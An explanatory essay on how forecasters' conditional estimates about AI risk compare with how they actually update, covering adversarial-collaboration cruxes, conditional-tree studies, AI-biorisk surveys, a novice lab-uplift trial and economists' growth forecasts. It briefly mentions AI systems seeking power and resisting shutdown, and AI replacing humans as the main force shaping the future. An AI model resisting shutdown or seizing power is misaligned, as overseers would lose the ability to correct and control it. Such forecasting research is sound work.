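If METR finds the dangerous abilities, both become more worried, but Yael's estimate rises far more, so the gap between them widens. The gap narrows only if METR finds nothing and Yael's estimate falls a little. To average the two outcomes, the researchers combine the pair's odds into a single 22.2% probability that METR finds the abilities. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the institute's logarithmic scale, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement, hence the study's headline figure that one of its best cruxes would close about 5% of the gap.

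At Yael's own 31.5% probability of an alarming METR finding, the expected gap between Yael and Blake is 22.7 points, the same as today. At Blake's 15%, it is 20.9. Blake can expect Yael to move closer because Blake thinks Yael overrates the chance of an alarming finding, but Yael can't coherently expect to move towards Blake. In percentage points, then, all of the expected convergence comes from their disagreement about how likely the finding is.

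A perfect crux is an event that two people disagree about the likelihood of, while agreeing on what the risk would be if it did or didn't happen. In the institute's invented example, Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Learning whether it happened would remove 99% of their disagreement. Nobody in the study found a question like that for the typical pair.

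The answers to some questions would probably widen the gap between concerned and sceptical forecasters. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30%, and would lower that to 15% if three of the five alignment researchers halved their estimates but raise it to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, put the risk at one in a billion and would keep that estimate either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so Riley's estimate would most likely rise and move further from Claire's.

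### Agreement over a thousand years

The two sides came much closer when the researchers asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. The harms included AI causing extinction, halving the human population, or making life so bad that people on average rate it below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
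| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(These are also separate medians, which is why the sceptics' column doesn't add up.) 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) concluded that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next thousand years. Several sceptics said this during the project, and one called a 1% risk high.

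Counting more kinds of harm cut the ratio between the two sides' forecasts from about 170 to 1 to less than 5 to 1, but it widened the gap before 2100 from 20 to 27 percentage points. The gap narrowed, to 10 points, only when the period was also extended. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about when AI becomes dangerous, as well as whether it would kill everyone. The closer agreement over the longer period shouldn't carry too much weight, because no one has a record of forecasting the year 3000, and people with very little to go on may give middling numbers for that reason alone.

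The sceptics and the concerned participants gave similar odds of powerful AI arriving by 2100. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of thinking by then, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. The sceptics' reasons for expecting such a long delay included slow progress in robotics, the many niche tasks that would still need people, and the possibility that society would choose not to deploy AI widely.

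This helps explain why news about AI capabilities would move the sceptics so little. They were already nearly sure that powerful AI would arrive by 2100, but they expected centuries to pass between AI that can do most of our thinking and AI that runs the world. Only news that bears on that gap could change their minds about the risk.

### Building questions from interviews

There may be more decisive questions than the collaboration's. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of finding them. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each.

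1. The interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, meaning a population below 5,000.
2. She named an event that might happen by an early date such as 2030, that she thought at least 10% likely, and that would change her estimate a good deal. She then gave the new estimate.
3. She supposed that this event had happened and repeated the exercise for later dates, such as 2050 and 2070.

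This produced one sequence of future events, usually one in which the danger grew. Question writers then turned the events into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, which let the researchers discard most of them. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. Eleven concerned experts answered some of the same questions.

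In the last step, seven superforecasters took four of the most informative questions and considered all 16 combinations, or branches, of yes and no answers. They estimated each branch's probability and the risk of extinction if it occurred. The researchers made sure the 16 probabilities added up to 100% and showed each forecaster the overall risk implied by their answers, calculated with the law of total probability using 16 terms instead of two.

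The average implied risk was 0.94%. It rose to 6.2% on the branch where extinction-level pathogens become cheap and feasible and AI systems accidentally kill more than a million people without an effective response. The risk would be 10.7 times the starting figure if all four warning signs appeared and 0.3 times if none did. So the forecasters expected to learn much more from several questions together than from any single one. The adversarial collaboration did not ask about combinations, so we can't infer from its 5% figure for a single crux how far the sides would converge after a decade of varied evidence.

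To test whether the interviews had produced more informative questions, McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters (p = 0.025). Among later ones, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.10). The most informative popular question, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the alignment of superintelligence, provided 0.28% of the maximum possible information, and two others, about chess and films, provided none.

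The ninefold figure probably overstates the method's advantage. The researchers had already screened most of the interview questions using the same superforecasters' quick answers, whereas they chose the platform questions for their popularity, and people may enjoy forecasting questions that have no bearing on extinction. The averages also depend heavily on a few forecasters. The top question for 2030 asked whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of voting, banking, housing or the like. It scored 3.6% on average, but one forecaster's score was 25%, and without that person the average would be about 0.5%. This forecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk from AI from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The event therefore accounted for 0.05 percentage points (0.5% of 10%), or half, of this person's original risk estimate.

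Forecasters in the study also often gave incoherent answers at first, even though they were experienced. The survey software checked that the risk of extinction was at least as large as the chance of the crux multiplied by the risk if the crux happened. Someone who puts the risk at 1%, the crux at 20% and the risk given the crux at 10% fails this check, because that one route to extinction already has a 2% chance. The researchers asked them to revise answers that failed the check, which is partly why the published conditionals are coherent.

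Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public answer four of the questions. For each event, forecasters can give the chance that it happens, the overall risk, the risk if it happens and the risk if it doesn't. When the same person gives all four numbers, we can check whether their overall risk equals the average of the two conditional risks, weighted by how likely they think the event is.

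### Stubborn people, missing evidence or poor questions?

After two months of argument, the typical pair had found nothing due by 2030 that would resolve more than a small part of their disagreement. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary debated whether this counts against the concerned forecasters. One suggested that the concerned have to use long arguments because they are predicting a break with precedent, while the sceptics can point to the past. Another agreed that this was probably right, but replied that a long, complicated argument is probably a bad one if it fails to persuade clever people with excellent forecasting records. The second commenter also thought the concerned had more reason to be biased, because if they are right about AI, they are among the most important people in history.

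But small expected updates are poor evidence of stubbornness. The real test is what people do when an event they were asked about happens. The median sceptic would multiply the risk by ten if METR found the dangerous abilities, and this adds little to the expected update only because the same person gives the finding a 1% chance. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to ever raising it above 1%, because the starting estimate would then have to be higher. Claire, who would ignore the alignment researchers whatever they said, looks more stubborn, though distrusting the other side's experts isn't irrational in itself.

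Most participants could also name something that would move them. For at least half of each side, their best question was 5% to 10% as informative as the crystal ball. For a concerned participant who put the risk at 25%, that is like a one-in-five chance of an event that would lower that estimate to about 6%. These figures are somewhat inflated, because taking each person's highest score from more than 30 hasty answers favours errors that happened to raise the score. Participants still had cruxes, but the two sides mostly had different ones. The concerned wanted to know whether alignment was working, and the sceptics wanted to know whether AI had done serious harm or could get hold of lethal technology.

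Poor questions are part of the explanation. Both sides thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek power and resist shutdown as a means to other goals, yet a question asking for four peer-reviewed demonstrations of such behaviour had no value for the median person on either side. One participant thought demonstrations would be easy to produce, and another complained that the answer depended entirely on who was judging. The METR question, on a similar topic, was the best in the study. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another way to compare views, in which one person uses the structure of another's model but fills in her own probabilities. That could show where two people disagree even if no single event would divide them.

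Better wording has limited value if the decisive evidence comes later. In the conditional-trees study, questions about 2050 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum for the concerned experts, against 0.6% for questions about 2030. For the sceptical superforecasters, the later questions were hardly better than the earlier ones. The institute also argues that if one near-term question could settle a large disagreement, the people involved would probably already disagree less. That seems too strong as a general rule, since Alice and Bob are perfectly coherent and one question would settle almost all of their disagreement. But it does fit these participants, who disagreed about what the events would mean as well as whether they would happen.

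The main reason for the small expected updates therefore seems to be a shortage of near-term evidence that both sides would interpret the same way, though badly chosen questions also seem to contribute somewhat. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that motives that have little to do with evidence, and differences in outlook that people find hard to explain, may also play a part. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from what happened to other large animals after humans arrived. No benchmark result due by 2030 is direct evidence about which starting point is better.

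## Do forecasters then update as they said they would?

To check whether a forecaster updates as she predicted, researchers need her conditional estimate before the event and a second estimate after it. Most of the proposed cruxes for extinction from AI don't resolve until 2030 or later. Two studies of AI and biological risk come closer to this check, because their questions concerned evidence that arrived within months.

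### A virology test that AI passed early

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how that chance would change in thirteen scenarios about what AI could do.

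In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists that had taken the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix virology experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% initially and at 1.5% in that scenario. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The two numbers make sense together only if a forecaster gives the scenario well under a 20% chance, since at 20% the scenario alone would account for the whole 0.3% (0.2 × 1.5%). The forecasters' timelines easily met this condition. The scenario supposed that AI would reach the result in the first quarter of 2026, but most participants didn't expect it until after 2030, according to a memo from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study.

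OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team by April 2025, a few months after the forecasters answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that AI had probably also reached a second of its scenarios, giving strong answers to long-form questions about creating biological threats.

So an expert with the median views who learned about o3, and nothing else relevant, should have raised her estimate fivefold. The result came a year earlier than in the scenario, but that leaves more time before 2028 for the ability to spread, so it is hardly a reason for a smaller increase. Neither the memo nor the institute's summary reports a second round of answers from the same 68 people, so we don't know whether they updated as they said they would.

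### What happened when novices got AI help

The other study has a second round. Its subject is a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in summer 2025. Of these, 77 participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual biosecurity filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

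The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to find their own protocols and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive through three rounds of regrowth, assembling two loops of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

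Four people with AI succeeded, and five without it. Before the results were known, 77 forecasters had predicted something quite different.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virology specialists did worst, but there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups of forecasters could be due to chance. The organisers also overestimated how many participants would succeed. They chose the trial's size by assuming that 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it.

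Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped. Active Site cautions in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the ratio of 2.25 implied by the forecasters' medians. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

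The forecasters clearly overestimated the success rate with AI. Four of the 77 people succeeded, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%. That makes 27% far too high, and even the superforecasters' 16% looks high. Someone who had expected a quarter of AI-assisted novices to succeed therefore learned a good deal from the result, while someone who had expected AI to raise a very low success rate only slightly learned little.

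The more detailed results slightly favour AI. In the cell task, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without (p = 0.059), and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. The researchers also pooled the trial's five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. AI was least useful for assembling DNA, where the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

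### Twenty-six down, nine up

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the 77 forecasters (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. Three months later the researchers told them the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

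One would expect people who had overestimated AI's help to move in that direction. If everyone who changed their answer had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 9 would occur about 0.6% of the time.

The size of the change is harder to determine. Parry and colleagues report that the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, but they are inconsistent about which group the 0.3% describes. In the main text, it is the median for all 77 forecasters. In a footnote, it is the median for the 65 who answered twice, and the median for the full group is 0.2%. If the footnote is right, comparing everyone's first answers with the later ones would show no fall, so the individual counts are better evidence that forecasters changed their estimates.

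One purpose of the first survey was to record how different trial results would change each person's view of the risk. But Parry and colleagues don't publish a comparison of each person's advance answer with that person's later estimate. The conditional estimates they do publish are medians, and they concern a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models.

| Novices who succeed with AI in 2026 | Median risk of an outbreak in 2028 |
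|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

It is also unclear which of the two surveys these come from, which affects how coherent the forecasters look. Before the results, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices to succeed with mid-2025 models and had little reason to expect less from better ones. A person with that expectation and the conditionals in the table should put the overall risk at a little over 0.7%, but the median forecaster put it at 0.3% or less. The risk rises in nearly a straight line with the success rate, so uncertainty about the rate barely changes the 0.7% figure.

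After the results, the median forecast for a repeat in 2026 was only 7%. Combined with the same table, that implies a risk of about 0.34%, while the median forecaster now gave 0.2%. Rounding and the use of medians from different people could explain a gap that small, so the table fits the second survey better. If it comes from the first, the typical forecaster linked AI's laboratory help to the danger when asked about the two together, but left most of that link out of the overall estimate.

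### What moved them?

Besides learning the result of the trial, the forecasters saw one another's forecasts, and the spread of their risk estimates narrowed noticeably. Someone who discovers that she is a hundred times more worried than her peers might lower her estimate for that reason alone. This can't easily explain why so many more forecasters lowered their estimates than raised them, because a pull towards the middle should bring high estimates down and low ones up in roughly equal numbers. It could still account for some of the 26 and several of the nine.

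The trial should have surprised the most accurate forecasters least, so if people had been responding to their own errors, these forecasters should have lowered their risk estimates less often than the rest. Parry and colleagues identified the 15 forecasters who were most accurate on 12 questions about the trial. Six of them lowered their estimates, eight kept them and one raised theirs. The share who lowered their estimates, 40%, was the same as among everyone else (20 out of 50).

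Fifteen people are too few to support a firm conclusion. Two-thirds of them were superforecasters, and the median superforecaster had also expected AI to double the success rate, so they too may have had forecasts to correct. But there is no evidence in the counts that those with more to learn from the trial responded more.

The 30 who didn't change their answers may have had good reason not to. The trial was about untrained people using the models of mid-2025, while the outbreak question covered every human cause, including accidental laboratory leaks and deliberate releases by trained scientists. If a forecaster attributes a tenth of her 0.3% to novices with AI, and the trial persuades her to halve that part, her new total is 0.285%, which she will round to 0.3%.

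Some of the nine who went up may have had good reasons as well. A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), said that people had disagreed sharply about whether novices could do this sort of work at all. About one in 17 participants finished all three tasks in eight weeks without a teacher. Unaided novices were also much better at growing cells than Hong and colleagues had expected, although sterile technique is thought to be hard to learn without an experienced teacher. A forecaster who had expected nearly everyone to fail should become more worried, regardless of how much the AI helped.

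Parry and colleagues report that the forecasters had also predicted how many novices could carry out a full virus-building protocol over several months. After seeing the results, the forecasters cut those predictions a lot and their estimates of outbreak risk a little. The law of total probability would lead us to expect this if novices account for only part of the danger, but we can't tell from the published medians whether the estimates of outbreak risk fell by the right amount.

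### Should the starting estimate have been 1.5%?

AI had already matched the top team of virologists before anyone forecast the Active Site trial. Active Site first approached the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025, four months after the o3 result. According to the experts in the 2025 study, that result should have raised the risk to 1.5%. Yet before predicting the trial, the forecasters put the risk at 0.3%, the same figure the earlier experts had given before AI passed the test. Neither research team discusses this discrepancy.

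Chance can't explain this. No more than a quarter of the trial forecasters gave a figure above 1%, so 1.5% was well above the group's typical forecast.

The difference in wording makes the conflict slightly worse. The earlier study counted only epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people, whereas the later one also counted outbreaks that do $1 trillion of damage. The broader definition can't make the event less likely, so the later estimates should have been higher, if anything.

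A difference between the two groups of people is a better explanation, but only a partial one. Superforecasters made up about two-fifths of the later group and might worry less about biology, but in the earlier study they answered much as the experts did. The two groups also seem to agree about how practical skill affects the risk. In the 2025 study, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median trial forecaster put it at 1.3% if half of AI-assisted novices completed the core tasks. These conditions differ, because influenza is harder to make than the virus in the trial, but people with very different views of biological risk would be unlikely to give such similar estimates.

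Some of the later forecasters may not have known about the o3 result, and Parry and colleagues don't report whether they asked. Forecasters who hadn't heard about it can't be blamed for not updating on it, and the more of them there were, the less the median would have risen. The superforecasters seem more likely to have missed it than the biosecurity experts, who follow such tests for a living.

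Those who did know may have learned other things at the same time. METR's post notes that AI companies had spent months building filters against biological misuse. In the 2025 study, experts lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, close to where it had started, when they assumed safeguards of that kind and a legal requirement for synthetic DNA companies to screen their customers and orders. Better filters alone would justify a smaller reduction.

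The wording of the question might matter too. Eva, Shear and Fitelson's *Four Approaches to Supposition* distinguishes indicative from subjunctive suppositions. An expert given "If AI has matched the virologists" adds that fact to what she believes about the actual world. Given "If AI were to match the virologists", she may instead imagine the world changed only in that respect, with the filters of early 2025 still in place. Conditionalization applies to the indicative kind. The institute's published descriptions of the 2025 scenarios mostly use the subjunctive, and an expert who took them that way was estimating how much damage the ability would do, which isn't quite the same as predicting what she would believe once AI had it.

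The most convincing explanation comes from comparing two of the 2025 experts' answers. They gave a probability of 1.5% if AI matched the best virologists on a written test and 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza. Taken literally, a good test result worried them at least as much as the disaster it was meant to warn of. They were probably treating the test as a sign of everything else an AI that passed it could do. Then o3 passed, years before most of them expected, and very little changed in daily life. People who had watched this could reasonably conclude that the test was a poorer sign than it had seemed, and a lower conditional probability would then be a coherent response to new evidence.

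The trial later supported this. METR's post reports that o3 had outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities. The novices in the trial could use o3, among other models, and hardly any of them succeeded. But the trial can't explain the 0.3%, because the forecasters gave that figure before they knew the result, when most of them expected AI to help a great deal.

What one group said it would believe seems to conflict with what a similar group believed when the time came. This probably reflects inflated conditional estimates more than a refusal to update, but we can't be sure because the two samples were of different people. The institute could find out by asking the original 46 experts for their current estimates and, where those aren't near their earlier conditional ones, asking why.

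### Learning is not the same as supposing

Psychologists have compared supposing with learning under much more controlled conditions. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, ran three experiments with Princeton undergraduates. In each, one group learned a fact and another only supposed it, and both then estimated the probability of something related. The researchers matched each supposer with a learner who had answered the same questions in the same order.

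The first two experiments used decks of 20 cards, each showing a dog or a duck and a green or yellow square. One deck had nine green dogs, two green ducks, one yellow dog and eight yellow ducks. The students saw the cards go by too fast to count, then shuffled the deck and drew one face down. A learner might see that the card had a dog on it and then estimate the chance that the square was green, which was nine in ten for that deck. A supposer made the same estimate without seeing any of the card, by supposing that it had a dog on it. If people conditionalize, the two groups should give the same answers on average.

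The third experiment was closer to forecasting. The students judged whether Bill Clinton had won particular swing states in the 1992 presidential election. Learners watched the experimenter look up the real result for one state and then estimated the chance that a second state had gone the same way. Supposers made the same estimate after imagining the first result. A third group of 20 judged the second state without hearing about any other.

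| | Learned | Supposed |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, first set of decks | 9 points | 16 points |
| Average error, second set of decks | 13 points | 21 points |
| Average probability that the second state went the same way | 64% | 53% |
| Squared error in the election task (lower is better) | 0.18 | 0.25 |

In all three experiments the learners were more accurate than the supposers, and in the election task they also reacted more strongly. Students who hadn't heard about any other state gave an average of 51%. Learning another state's result raised that average by 13 percentage points, while supposing one raised it by two, which is no more than noise. The supposers' squared error was 0.25, the same as they would have got by answering 50% every time.

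Zhao and colleagues suggest that people may lack the imagination to work out what they would think if an event really happened. They ask readers to picture lions roaming the neighbourhood and predict how confident they would then be about everything else.

Their summary, that supposing something has less impact than learning it, rests mainly on the election experiment. In the card experiments, the two groups' average answers were almost identical, although the supposers made larger errors. With the first set of decks, the supposers' answers were more extreme than the learners'.

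The election experiment also has a flaw that could exaggerate the difference. Each learner saw a real result in each of five rounds, so by the last round she knew how five states had voted, while her matched supposer knew none of the results. Some of the learners' greater confidence and accuracy may have come from this extra information. That part of the difference wouldn't violate conditionalization, which only covers people who have learned just the one fact in question. Different students did the learning and the supposing, so the experiment also didn't test anyone's prediction about herself.

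If the election result carries over to forecasting, people's conditional answers will tend to understate how much they will change their forecasts. The superforecasters and AI safety researchers who argued for two months in 2023 found no single question that would close more than a small part of the gap between a typical pair. If so, the updates they expected might be small partly because they failed to imagine how they would react. A sceptic who says that a frightening finding about AI would raise her estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% could raise it well above 1% when she reads the finding in the news.

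The biological forecasts don't show that pattern. On the virology test, the update forecasters said they would make was larger than any visible afterwards. On the novice trial, their later beliefs were close to what they had said, if the published conditional forecasts do come from the first survey. The forecast risk given a 5% success rate was 0.3%, and the median after the actual result of 5.2% was 0.2%.

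Surveys and laboratory experiments might differ because of how researchers ask the question. The Princeton supposers gave a single number and never had to say what they thought without the supposition. A forecaster in the 2025 study gave her overall estimate, then went through a list of thirteen advances in AI and could change the number for each. She might naturally assume that an event on such a list should change her estimate. When one of the events happens, she hears about it among a lot of other news, and nobody prompts her to connect it with a number she wrote months earlier.

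A simple experiment could test this conjecture. When an event from an earlier survey happens, researchers could ask all the forecasters for a new estimate, after reminding half of them of the event and of how they had said it would change their estimate. If only the reminded half moved to the estimates they had predicted, the others would have failed to connect the news with the risk. If neither half moved, the forecasters would have changed their minds about what the event meant, and researchers could ask them why.

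## Do experts disagree about capabilities or about what follows from them?

Forecasters who update exactly as they said they would can still end up disagreeing more. Suppose two economists, Ines and Omar, forecast annual US economic growth.

| | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 30% | 5% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Omar | 10% | 3% | 2% | 2.1% |

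Ines and Omar's overall forecasts are 0.8 points apart. If AI then progresses rapidly and both conditionalize on that, Ines will forecast 5% and Omar 3%. They will no longer disagree about capabilities, but the gap between their forecasts will have more than doubled. If they had disagreed only about the chance of rapid progress, the same news would have made their forecasts equal.

So whether news about AI can settle a dispute depends on what the dispute is about. The best evidence on this concerns economic growth.

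### Five groups, three scenarios

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. It described three scenarios for 2030.

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a skilled person a day.
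- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as quickly as people.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and compresses years of research into months or days.

The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it. Participants estimated the probability of each scenario, forecast growth under each one, and gave an unconditional growth forecast. The table shows their median forecasts of annual growth, with the industry and policy groups combined as "AI experts".

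| | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 if rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists and AI experts together gave a median forecast of about 4% economic growth by the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, compared with an average of 2.4% over the five years before the survey. The average economist gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid progress (14% to rapid alone), so the typical economist expected much more capable AI but an economy growing at its usual pace.

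Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited. Correcting for these differences lowered their forecast for the late 2040s under rapid progress from 4% to 3.5%.

### Do the forecasts fit together?

As with risk estimates, a coherent overall forecast should be close to the probability-weighted average of the scenario forecasts. As a group, the economists were coherent by this standard. Their median forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate and 3.3% under rapid. Weighted by the average probabilities they gave the scenarios, these forecasts average 2.47%, close to their median overall forecast of 2.5%.

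The AI experts' forecasts for the late 2040s fit less well. Their scenario medians of 2.6%, 4.0% and 5.3% imply at least 3.5% overall, but the experts forecast 3.0%. This isn't necessarily incoherent, because the medians come from different people. Also, participants gave the midpoint of the range they expected, and a small chance of very fast growth raises the average of a range more than its midpoint.

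Karger and colleagues also made the comparison for each person, but they flagged an answer only if the weighted average differed from the overall forecast by more than five times the overall forecast. Someone who forecast 2.5% growth would pass with a weighted average anywhere between −10% and 15%. It was practically impossible to fail on the share of adults in the labour force, which most people put at around 61%. The threshold may be a misprint. Either way, the appendix doesn't report how many people failed or how large the typical gap was.

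The researchers also ran a more useful check, based on the rule that a person's overall forecast can't coherently be higher or lower than all three of her scenario forecasts. They invited experts who broke this rule to revise their answers, and dropped the forecasts of those who didn't. For growth to 2030, that left 113 of the 121 economists and AI experts. They didn't offer the public this chance, and only 295 of the 401 remained. About a quarter of the public had therefore given an overall forecast that no set of scenario probabilities could justify.

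### Splitting up the variance

To find out what experts disagree about, Karger and colleagues pooled everyone's forecasts and measured their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They merged slow and moderate progress into one scenario, then split the variance into four parts. Suppose Ines and Omar are also each uncertain about growth within either scenario, with a standard deviation of one percentage point.

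1. *Each person's uncertainty within a scenario.* This is one point squared, or 1.00.
2. *Disagreement about growth in the same scenario.* They agree about growth without rapid progress, but are two points apart with it. Ines thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Omar does, so her forecast gets three-quarters of the weight in that scenario, and the pooled mean is 4.5%. The average squared distance from that mean is 0.75. Rapid progress has a pooled chance of 20%, so this part is 0.2 × 0.75, or 0.15.
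3. *Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen.* The pooled forecasts for the two scenarios, 4.5% and 2%, are 2.5 points apart, which is 6.25 when squared. For someone who gives rapid progress a probability of p, the variance is p(1 − p) times that. The average of p(1 − p) for Ines and Omar is 0.15, which makes this part 0.94.
4. *Disagreement about how likely rapid progress is.* Each of their probabilities is 0.1 away from the average of 20%, so this part is 0.1² × 6.25, or 0.06.

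The total is 2.15. The table gives each part as a share of the total, alongside the real results.

| | Ines and Omar | Economists, growth to 2030 | Economists, labour force in 2050 | AI experts, labour force in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 46.5% | 78.7% | 56.7% | 34.0% |
| Disagreement about effects | 7.0% | 16.1% | 39.7% | 61.7% |
| Uncertainty about the scenario | 43.6% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
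| Disagreement about AI progress | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

Most of the variance in the growth forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Within the part that comes from disagreement between economists, differences over the effects of AI account for about fifty times as much variance as differences over its progress.

Despite that ratio, economists disagree about AI progress. The middle half of them gave the slow scenario probabilities from 17% to 60%. But the fourth part multiplies disagreement about probabilities by the squared gap between the scenarios, and on average economists expected rapid progress to add only about one point to growth. They could therefore disagree a lot about AI progress without this making their growth forecasts differ much. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability forecast only slightly higher growth.

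The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about effects. Because it merges slow and moderate progress, two economists who disagree about which of those is more likely will seem to disagree about the economy. Since the two scenarios' median growth forecasts differ by only 0.6 percentage points, this probably accounts for no more than two of the 16.1 percentage points. Participants may also have interpreted "rapid" differently. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect, because people who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, imagining faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

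If rapid progress arrived, the economists would probably move further apart, as Ines and Omar did. The middle half of the economists' overall forecasts for 2025–2029 runs from 2.0% to 3.0%, compared with 2.9% to 4.5% under rapid progress.

A second sample, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but forecast the same 2.5% growth to 2030. Moving ten percentage points of probability from slow progress to rapid should add only about 0.13 points to growth, so coherent economists should still give nearly identical growth forecasts. For the late 2040s, the panel's economists forecast 3.0% growth, half a point higher than the main sample. Different views about AI progress can't explain most of that gap, because the panel's economists also forecast about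 half a point more growth within each scenario.

### The case that the dispute is about AI

Published estimates vary far more than these survey answers. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that estimates of how much AI might add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1% to 30%. The economist Tom Cunningham, quoted by Karger and colleagues, thinks such differences come mainly from different expectations about capabilities: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

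Economists who agreed completely about how technology affects growth could still publish very different forecasts if they made different assumptions about AI's capabilities. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, points out that Daron Acemoglu's growth estimate of 0.06% a year and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's of 1% a year both effectively assume that AI will get no better. In Epoch AI's GATE model, AI automates all work by 2034, and world output has grown tenfold by then.

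Both findings could be right, because they concern different comparisons. People who build models choose what kind of AI to assume, and their choices differ enormously, which can hide disagreements about AI's effects. The survey brought out those disagreements by having all participants consider the same three scenarios.

The size of the expected effects matters too. If Ines and Omar agreed that rapid progress would bring 20% growth, but still put the chances of rapid progress at 30% and 10%, their overall growth forecasts would be 7.4% and 3.8%, and they would disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Cunningham's reading may therefore be correct for people who agree that very capable AI would transform the economy but disagree about whether it is coming.

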